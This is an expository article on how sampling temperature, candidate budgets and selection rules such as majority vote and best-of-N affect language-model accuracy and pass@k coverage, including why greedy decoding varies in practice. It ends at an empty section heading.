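# Sampling Temperature and Best-of-N Budgets in Language Model Reasoning: When More Candidates Stop Helping

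## Temperature, candidate answers and ways of choosing among them

Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters into the text a language model writes. The model's replies to the same question are nearly identical at a low temperature, but at a high temperature they differ in wording and often in substance. This variation is useful because someone who wants a correct answer can generate many replies and use a rule to choose which one to return. The practice suits questions with one right answer, such as problems in arithmetic, mathematics or science, and it can raise accuracy considerably without further training. Eight attempts take roughly eight times the computation of one. Whether more attempts are worth the extra computation depends on the temperature, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.

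### From token scores to probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it processes all the text so far, including the question, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text before the next step. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025, *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*).

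Temperature comes in just before the softmax. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 3, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5, and dividing each by that total gives the middle row below.

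| Temperature | Token A (score 3) | Token B (score 2) | Token C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Temperature changes the relative probabilities of the tokens but not their order. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), so token A is about 400 times as likely as token C at T = 0.5, 20 times as likely at T = 1 and 4.5 times as likely at T = 2. Token C, the least likely, gains the most proportionally, with its probability growing more than fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom row.

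At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. No step is random, so repeating it gives the same answer each time. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 attempts per question at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, but only one at T = 0.

Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, while min-p truncation keeps the tokens that are at least a fixed fraction as likely as the top one. In the bottom row of the table, a top-p of 0.85 or a min-p of 0.3 would remove token C. Truncation matters most at high temperatures, where unlikely tokens hold more of the total probability.

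### Working before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its working before it answers, usually by putting a few worked examples in front of the question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a car park that has three cars in it when two more arrive. Instead of replying only "5", the model writes that there are three cars already, that two more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, before giving the answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model doesn't have to produce the result in a single step.

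In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school word problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give the final answer directly instead of writing out its working first. Newer reasoning models routinely write long working. Most of the variety among samples arises in this working, because a different token early on can lead the model to a different answer, or to the same answer by a different route.

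### Four ways to pick an answer

A candidate, also called a rollout, sample or trace, is one complete attempt at a question, including the working and the final answer. The budget, N, is the number of candidates the user draws for each question. The selection rule is the procedure that turns those N candidates into one returned answer.

Majority vote returns the most common final answer and ignores the working. It needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for integers but harder for algebra. Wu and colleagues use a symbolic mathematics program to decide whether two expressions are equivalent. Best-of-N uses a scorer to rate every candidate and returns the one with the highest rating. The scorer is usually a reward model, a trained model that scores candidates without access to the correct answer. Weighted best-of-N combines the two methods by adding up the scores of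 all candidates that share a final answer and returning the answer with the highest total. A perfect checker always recognises a correct candidate. Unit tests come close to this for computer code, but for most questions a perfect checker exists only in experiments, where the researchers have the correct answers.

The rules can select different answers to the same question. In an example that Wang and colleagues reproduce, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? The correct answer is 25 miles. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B model subtracted 20 from 60, left out the second stop and answered 40. The eight candidates below and their reward scores are made up for illustration.

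| Candidate | Working | Final answer | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 60 − 20 | 40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | (60 − 15) − 20 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 20 + 15 | 35 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 60 − 15 | 45 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 60 − 20 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 60 − 15 | 45 | 0.65 |

Majority vote returns 40, which has three votes, while 25 and 45 have two each. Best-of-N returns 35, because the reward model overrates candidate 5. Weighted best-of-N returns 45, whose scores total 1.35, compared with 1.05 for 25, 0.90 for 35 and 0.85 for 40. The perfect checker returns 25, the correct answer.

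With a budget of four, best-of-N and weighted best-of-N would also have returned 25. Candidates 5 to 8 made both return a wrong answer. Adding candidates can't make a perfect checker do worse, because any correct candidate stays in the pool.

### Coverage and how to estimate it

Coverage, often written pass@N or pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. It equals the accuracy a user would get with a perfect checker, so no rule that returns one of the candidates' answers can exceed it. With one candidate, coverage is single-answer accuracy, or pass@1.

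The obvious way to measure pass@k, drawing k candidates per question and noting whether any is right, gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each question before averaging over all questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct candidate. In Henry's case n = 8 and c = 2. For k = 1 the estimate is 0.25, for k = 2 it is 1 − 15/28, or 0.46, and for k = 4 it is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

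Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k by putting the observed success rate p = c/n into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a biased result. Suppose a model solves a question half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and someone draws only two candidates. Both are wrong a quarter of the time, one is right half the time, and both are right a quarter of the time. This shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in those cases, which averages 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75. With Henry's eight candidates, the shortcut would put pass@4 at 0.68.

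A practical selection rule can fall far short of coverage. Chen and colleagues report that a version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one candidate per problem, and 77.5% with 100 candidates and the unit tests as a perfect checker. When they instead chose the candidate whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, it solved 44.5%, which achieved about a sixth of the possible gain.

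### The origin of voting over sampled reasoning

The first of these methods was best-of-N with a trained scorer. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 candidates for each word problem, used a separate model, which they called a verifier, to estimate the chance that each was correct, and returned the top one. They also tried taking a vote among the highest-ranked candidates. Wang and colleagues then dropped the verifier. Their method, self-consistency, prompts a model to work step by step, samples a set of candidates and takes a majority vote over the final answers. It needs no training or labelled data. Most later papers use "self-consistency" and "majority vote" interchangeably.

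Voting relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however much they differ, tend to end at the same answer, while mistakes scatter. With 40 candidates per question, PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4% on a set of school word problems. The smaller LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2, with 20 billion parameters, from 4.1% to 7.3%. The paper also makes a fairer comparison by giving greedy decoding 40 answers. LaMDA's greedy answers, each produced with the worked examples in a different order, reached only 19.2% when put to a vote. The hypothesis fails for Henry's candidates, three of which make the same mistake.

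Wang and colleagues also tested weighting each vote by the probability the model gave that candidate, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% with this method, no better than with a plain count, because the adjusted probabilities were nearly equal for all candidates, right or wrong. Weights can help only if they separate good candidates from bad ones, and in weighted best-of-N a reward model is meant to provide such weights.

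### The benchmarks

Six sets of questions recur in the evidence.

| Benchmark | Content | Answer format | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems of two to eight steps | A number | 1,319 in the test set |
| MATH-500 | Competition problems in algebra, geometry, probability and other topics | A number or a simplified expression | 500 |
| AIME | A US high-school mathematics competition | An integer from 0 to 999 | 30 a year |
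| GPQA | Biology, physics and chemistry questions by domain experts | One of four options | 448, of which 198 form the harder "Diamond" set |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional subjects | One of up to ten options | About 12,000 |
| Hi-ToM | Stories about what one character thinks another believes | One of 15 options | About 600 |

The GSM8K count comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024), which also lists 5,000 problems in the full MATH test set, the source of MATH-500. The GPQA total comes from the leaderboard site LLM Stats. The prompt lengths reported in *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) imply about 600 Hi-ToM questions, five per story.

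Researchers sometimes run only part of a benchmark. Wu and colleagues use 200 Hi-ToM problems, and their "MATH500" contains only the 134 questions at the highest difficulty level, so their scores are not directly comparable with others reported under the same benchmark names.

Answer format matters especially for coverage. With four options per question, 16 random guesses would include the right one at least once on 99% of questions. High coverage on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the questions, whereas a correct expression on MATH-500 is hard to guess.

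By 2026 the strongest models had little room left to improve on the two easiest sets. CodeSOTA's *math benchmarks*, a page that collects scores, lists GPT-5 at 99.2% on GSM8K and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 99.7%, which is about four wrong answers out of 1,319. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of the problems contain serious errors, which would be about 26 questions, so the remaining misses may be due more to flaws in the test than to the model.

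In January 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on MATH-500 with 96.4%, or 18 questions wrong. Vals AI now keeps its *MATH 500* page as an archive and no longer runs the test on new models. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did not publish MATH-500 scores for those models either.

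Extra candidates can add little when a single one is almost always correct, which is one reason much of the evidence on temperature and budgets comes from small models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.4% on the same Vals AI list, leaving 278 of the 500 questions on which it could improve. Small models also take little enough compute to run thousands of times. Wu and colleagues drew more than 12,000 candidates per question from each of four Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Some commercial models can't be tested at different temperatures. Vals AI set the temperature to 0 wherever it could, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode accepted only a temperature of 1, and OpenAI's o1 had no temperature setting.

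## Measuring how temperature changes the accuracy of a single answer

The simplest way to study temperature is a sweep, in which a researcher asks a model the same questions at several temperatures and records the single-answer accuracy at each, without using a selection rule. Most sweeps between T = 0 and T = 1 have found little change in average accuracy, but there are clear exceptions, and a steady average can hide large changes on individual questions.

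### Renze and Guven's experiment

Early advice on temperature rested mostly on anecdote. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of temperature on nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 2. They took multiple-choice questions from ten existing problem sets in science, mathematics, law, medicine, logic, English and common sense. They made a large exam with 100 questions from each set and a small one with ten from each. The models answered every question ten times at each temperature.

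The researchers used five prompts. The baseline prompt asked only for the answer. The second told the model it was an expert in the subject, the third told it to recite what it knew first, and the fourth told it to think step by step. The fifth combined these three instructions and added self-criticism. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers varied one thing at a time, raising the temperature in steps of 0.1.

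| What varied | Models | Prompts | Questions | Temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature range | GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 100 | 0 to 1.6 |
| Model | All nine | Step by step | 100 | 0 to 1.0 |
| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | All five | 100 | 0 to 1.0 |
| Subject | GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 1,000 | 0 to 1.0 |

Accuracy hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 1. Renze and Guven checked this with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the results together to detect whether some temperatures tend to rank higher than others. They chose it because the accuracies for single questions clustered near 0 and 1 instead of following a bell curve. For GPT-3.5 on the large exam, the p-value was 0.403, meaning that differences at least this large would arise about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect. No significant difference appeared for any of the nine models or five prompts. The lowest p-value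 was 0.072, for Llama 2 7B, which did no better than guessing.

These p-values overstate the evidence that temperature has no effect. The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes a separate set of questions at each temperature, but Renze and Guven used the same questions throughout. The large differences between easy and hard questions can then hide a small effect of temperature. Seven of the nine models had p-values above 0.95, though each model would have only a one-in-twenty chance of such a value if the test's assumptions held and temperature had no effect. A test that compared results on the same question across temperatures would have been more sensitive. Accuracy fell slightly for most models as the temperature rose, but the curves were flat enough that any effect the test missed was probably small.

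Results were significant for two of the ten subjects, analytical reasoning from the US law-school admission test (p < 0.001) and SAT mathematics (p = 0.019). A follow-up test showed that both results came from T = 0, where GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right all ten times or wrong all ten times. At higher temperatures, it got many of the same questions right on only some attempts. Accuracy on individual questions changed considerably, while average accuracy stayed about the same.

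Renze and Guven tested only GPT-3.5 above T = 1. Its accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at around T = 1.6, by which point the text was incoherent. They recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy. Other researchers have relied on their finding. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), for example, lists it among three reasons for testing models at T = 0.

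### Later sweeps

Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement with far more candidates, averaging Qwen3-4B's accuracy over 1,024 per question. Accuracy was nearly identical across temperatures on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, their set of hard MATH problems, Hi-ToM and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. With that many candidates, the standard error due to random sampling is at most 0.3 percentage points even on a 30-question AIME exam, compared with up to 1.6 points on Renze and Guven's small exam.

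Smaller comparisons on recent models also found little change. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four models answered 1,094 factual questions at T = 0 and again at T = 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each model. In *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions, the scores of 12 models differed by less than one point on average between T = 0 and T = 0.3, although this is a narrow temperature range.

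The effect of temperature on accuracy varies by model. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tests temperatures from 0 to 1 on mechanical-engineering tasks. Two Gemma 4 models were almost unaffected, but ministral-3's accuracy fell from 54% to 42%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved at higher temperatures when it reasoned before answering.

### How a flat average hides change

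Wu and colleagues attribute their flat averages to the many easy questions, which a model answers correctly at any temperature. Hard questions contribute almost nothing to the average. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-4B was right twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9, which changes the average over the 30 questions by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The difference could also be due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures would get no correct answers in 1,024 attempts about one time in seven.

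Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature changes accuracy on each question. They ran Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 candidates at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, which took about 14,000 GPU hours in total. They used these samples to build a temperature profile for each question, which gives the chance of solving it in one attempt at each temperature.

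Nearly all the profiles had one of two shapes. If greedy decoding solves the question, the profile starts at 1 and declines towards zero as the temperature rises. If greedy decoding fails, the profile starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then declines. Many profiles in this second group peak just above T = 0. These usually belong to easy questions, where a little randomness is enough to move the model off its wrong greedy answer.

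The two ends of the profile follow from how sampling works. Greedy decoding is repeatable, so the chance of success at T = 0 is either 0 or 1, and at very high temperatures the model writes nonsense. Orly and colleagues deduced the value at T = 0 this way rather than measuring it. The single peak is an observation, but the smooth curves are weak evidence for it because the fitting method allowed only one peak. The researchers report that very few questions departed from the pattern, and that most departures were small enough to be statistical noise.

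The two shapes can cancel out when averaged. As a hypothetical example, suppose greedy decoding solves six of ten questions and fails the other four, and that the questions within each group have the same profile.

| Temperature | Six questions solved at T = 0 | Four questions failed at T = 0 | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
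| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

At T = 0 the model solves the same six of the ten questions every time, while at T = 1 it has some chance of solving each of the ten. Average accuracy stays the same up to T = 1 because the small losses on those six questions add up to the same amount as the larger gains on the other four. Above T = 1, accuracy falls on both groups and the average drops sharply.

The balance depends on the model and the questions. Orly and colleagues' single-answer accuracies on LiveCodeBench, in percent, show how much it can vary.

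| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.5 | 34.4 | 17.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 58.0 | 38.9 | 18.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.0 | 57.3 | 40.2 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 56.3 | 21.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 50.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each column leaves out the questions that its model almost never solved at any temperature, so the columns can be used to compare temperatures for one model but not to rank the models. Qwen3-8B behaves as Renze and Guven would predict, and its accuracy stays nearly flat well beyond T = 1. GPT-OSS gains almost six points between T = 0.1 and T = 1.0. Qwen3-0.6B solves almost nothing at T = 0.1, and its average accuracy rises more than fourfold before it falls.

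The temperature at which accuracy collapses also varies between models. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, found that it is higher for larger models. The two Qwen3 models fit that pattern, but Mistral 7B declines at a much lower temperature than Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size.

### Multiple choice and free answers

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, provides the closest comparison of multiple-choice and numeric questions. The study ran 13 open-weight models on 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and 50 numeric questions from GSM8K. When temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice questions. Two of those six, both Llama models, lost 30 and 38 points on GSM8K, where no other model lost more than 12. These results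 count against Renze and Guven's suggestion that temperature might have had little effect in their experiment because the models could only choose from a list.

The format may not be the cause. The models' reasoning was about twice as long on MMLU-Pro, with a median of 398 tokens compared with 212, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. Most of the lost accuracy came from replies that reached the length limit or never stated an answer, which can happen in either format.

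Orly and colleagues' data show a different contrast. The table gives the temperature at which each model had its highest single-answer accuracy.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS 20B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (free answer) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hi-ToM (15 options) | 1.125 | 1.425 | 2.5 | 1.05 |

The high values for Hi-ToM are probably due largely to how the questions were chosen. The researchers kept only those that the model had solved less than 30% of the time at its best temperature. A random pick from 15 options is right about 7% of the time, so on a question that a model almost always gets wrong, more randomness can raise accuracy just by making its answer closer to a guess. Guessing doesn't help in this way on MATH-500, where the answers are open-ended. None of these experiments asked the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended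 form, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the format.

### Running a sweep

A useful sweep includes T = 0, the developer's recommended temperature, and enough higher values to show where accuracy starts to fall. The recommended temperature matters because some models are meant to be sampled at higher temperatures. According to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), Google advises T = 1.0 for its Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may reduce performance on complex tasks.

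Everything except temperature should stay fixed, including the questions, prompt, software, truncation settings and method of reading the answer. The length limit needs particular care because many replies can reach it, and temperature can change how many do. In La Rosa's experiment, OLMo-3 reached the limit on 47% of its MMLU-Pro answers at T = 0.7, although replies that hit the limit at that temperature were usually still coherent. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight. When the researchers raised its temperature from 0 to 0.6, the share of replies that hit the limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2% and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. Counting unfinished replies separately from wrong answers makes it possible to see such changes.

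A peak in accuracy can appear by chance when there are too few questions or attempts. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems, with one attempt per problem at each setting. With a plain prompt and reasoning switched on, they reported a peak of 59.0% (23 correct answers) at T = 0.4 and 0.7, compared with 53.8% (21) at T = 0 and 51.3% (20) at T = 1. Accuracy measured from one attempt at each of 39 problems can have a standard error of up to eight percentage points, so the data don't establish a best temperature.

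Ten or more attempts per question reduce this noise. A few attempts are useful even at T = 0, because *Self-Correction Bench* notes that the finite precision of computer arithmetic keeps the output from being perfectly repeatable. But more attempts can't make up for a small or unusual set of questions. La Rosa measured the uncertainty from the choice of questions with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The bootstrap keeps all attempts at a question together and compares each question's results at the two temperatures.

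*Blind Men and the Elephant* uses another paired method, McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result differs between two temperatures and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than in the other. If 30 questions went from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, the test would find no difference in accuracy, even though 60 results had changed. Repeated attempts are needed to tell which of those changes are due to temperature and which to chance.

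Single-answer accuracy can't show which temperature works best with a larger budget, even when it is measured precisely. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50%, and so does a model with a 50% chance of solving each question. With ten candidates per question, coverage is still 50% for the first model but 99.9% for the second.

Qwen3-8B shows the same effect on LiveCodeBench. Its single-answer accuracy is slightly higher at T = 0.1 than at T = 1.0, but its coverage with 512 candidates is 75.4% at T = 0.1 and 95.5% at T = 1.0. Choosing between these temperatures by single-answer accuracy alone would therefore reduce coverage with 512 candidates by about 20 percentage points.

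Estimating coverage from a temperature sweep requires the number of successful attempts on each question, not just the overall average. Estimating majority-vote accuracy also requires the final answers.

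## Why greedy decoding gains nothing from extra candidates

Greedy decoding produces the same candidate every time a model receives the same prompt. The first token is the same on every run, so the input for the second token is too, and so on until the reply ends. A budget of 16 therefore produces 16 identical candidates.

Extra greedy candidates are copies of the first, so they can't change the result under any selection rule. PaLM-540B's greedy answer to the bike-trip question was 40 miles, but the correct answer is 25. A majority vote over 16 greedy candidates would still return 40. Best-of-N would choose among 16 equal scores, and weighted best-of-N would add those scores together, but 40 would still be the only answer. A perfect checker would reject all 16.

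Coverage doesn't change either. Each question's chance of success is 0 or 1 under greedy decoding, so a model that solves 60 of 100 questions has 60% coverage whether it generates one candidate or a thousand.

### Low temperatures

A temperature slightly above 0 ends the exact repetition but still wastes most of the budget. Suppose that at T = 1 a model begins its solution with a wrong step 70% of the time and with the right step the other 30%. For simplicity, assume that each step is a single token and that the first step decides whether the final answer is correct.

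Dividing the scores by T raises the ratio of the two probabilities to the power 1/T. The ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33, at T = 1. At T = 0.2 it is (7/3)⁵, or about 69, so the right step has a probability of about 1 in 70.

| Temperature | Chance of the right step | Expected number among 16 candidates | Chance of at least one among 16 | Budget for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
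| 1.0 | 30% | 4.8 | 99.7% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2.5 | 93% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.2 | 21% | 209 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.003 | 0.3% | About 14,300 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No budget is enough |

At T = 0.2, all 16 candidates start with the same wrong step about four times out of five. Real solutions contain many points where the text could branch, so the candidates would rarely match word for word. But most of the variation comes from near-ties between tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at T = 1, the less likely one still has a probability of 0.45 at T = 0.2.

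Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, varied the temperature while sampling three candidates per question from Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and GPQA. They compared majority vote with two methods that show the model its candidates. In one, the model picks a candidate, and in the other it writes a new answer. All the methods improved as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, and all got worse above 1.0. At T = 0.2 they scored about the same, which would be expected if the three candidates were often near-copies. Coverage was also low at that temperature.

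In the same paper, majority vote over four candidates at T = 1.0 scored 86.4% on GSM8K, compared with 82.5% for greedy decoding, and coverage was 91.7%. On GPQA, majority vote scored 33.3%, compared with 32.1% for greedy decoding, and coverage was 61.2%. Guessing inflates the GPQA coverage, since three random guesses would include the right option 58% of the time, and four guesses 68%.

Varying the prompt is another way to get different candidates. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 87.1% with greedy decoding. Majority vote over three candidates scored 88.5% with ordinary sampling at T = 0.7, 88.9% with three differently worded prompts and 89.8% with three languages. The paper lists T = 0.7 for all its Gemma 2 candidates, so the runs that varied the prompt or language may also have used random sampling.

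Low temperatures also limit methods that choose between partial solutions. In *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model together with a value model, which estimates how promising an unfinished solution is. Their step-level beam search samples five possible next steps, keeps the step or steps that the value model rates highest, and repeats this until the solution is complete. If the five steps are nearly the same, ranking them makes little difference.

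At T = 1.0, the search scored 62.8% on the MATH test set when it kept one partial solution at a time and 66.3% when it kept three. Greedy decoding scored 53.6%, and majority voting over five candidates scored 61.8%. The search did worse at low temperatures, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity, but it still beat greedy decoding at every temperature they tried. One reason may be that a value model can pick out a single good step among five, whereas majority voting works only if the right answer is common.

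### Why real systems still vary at T = 0

In practice, the scores for the same prompt can differ slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives the same output, so He rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in a random order.

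Rounding changes the chosen token only when the top two scores are almost equal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token choices by Qwen2.5-0.5B when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), and in all of them the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which is roughly a 51% to 49% split at T = 1. The two first steps in the worked example are 0.85 apart. Rounding differences in this model were eight times as large in bfloat16, a coarser number format, but even there 99.9% of the changes in the gap were no more than 0.375. Rounding would therefore almost never make this model choose an option that trails the top one by as much as the right first step does.

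A single changed token can still alter everything after it. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". All 1,000 were identical when the software added numbers in the same order for every batch size. In a separate speed test, this fixed-order software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

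Long reasoning gives these small differences more chances to change the output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, produced different texts on different set-ups for more than 90% of the MATH-500 questions in bfloat16, but for only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Its bfloat16 accuracy had a standard deviation across set-ups of about nine percentage points on the 30 AIME questions, but only one point on MATH-500.

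Hosted models can vary even more. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times at T = 0 on eight multiple-choice tasks. The table shows four of their results, in percent. "Ruin names" asks for the funniest small change to the name of a band or film.

| Model and task | Median accuracy | Coverage over ten runs | Questions with the same answer every time | Questions with the same text every time |
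|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 38.0 | 39.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 69.0 | 88.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o, ruin names | 90.8 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o's coverage in college mathematics was 19 points above its median accuracy, so extra requests at T = 0 can sometimes help on a hosted service, though part of that gain may be lucky guessing. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about why outputs varied, since they didn't control the servers. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without speed optimizations, the output was deterministic.

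This accidental variation is a poor substitute for sampling because the user can't set its size or rely on it to occur. Over ten runs on the same mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's coverage was only one point higher than its median accuracy. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that in texts of 384 tokens, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps when the batch size was 8 or 16, but at none when it was 32. At 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed anything. Sending all copies of a prompt together may not produce variation either, because most software for the main calculations treats every position in a batch alike.

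### Comparing sampled and greedy candidates

*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) appears to test majority voting over greedy candidates directly. It draws six candidates per question at T = 0.8 and top-p = 0.9, using questions from Open-Platypus, which covers science, mathematics and coding. A language model judge chooses the most consistent final answer, and a separate verifier model compares it with the reference solution. The verifier accepted 64.9% of the answers with sampling and 56.2% with what the paper calls self-consistency combined with greedy decoding.

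The paper doesn't explain how it obtained several greedy candidates. Its abstract describes the baseline as "greedy single-pass decoding", which suggests only one candidate per question. Six exact copies would have given the same result anyway, so the 8.7-point difference is best understood as the gain from replacing one greedy candidate with six sampled ones.

The size of that gain is uncertain. The paper names neither the model nor the number of questions, and the verifier could make mistakes. In the paper's two other experiments, the verifier accepted 48.7% and 47.2% of single answers, possibly because the models were different. Those rates are 7.5 and 9 points below the greedy result, a difference about as large as the reported gain.

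Comparing one greedy candidate with six sampled ones changes both the temperature and the budget. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) separates their effects by including a single candidate sampled at T = 0.7. The difference between that candidate and the greedy one is due to temperature, and any further gain from more candidates at T = 0.7 is due to the budget. This control takes little compute, since in one setting the sampled solutions averaged 297 tokens and the greedy ones 292.

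Sampling with a weak selection rule can do worse than greedy decoding. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tests models that translate questions into database queries. One setup sampled up to three candidate queries at T = 0.7 and returned the first that found any data. GPT-4o scored 0.467 on GLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 0.527 for a single greedy candidate. Sampling stopped at the first candidate on at least 79% of questions, so the experiment mostly compared one sampled candidate with one greedy candidate.

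### Checking for duplicate candidates

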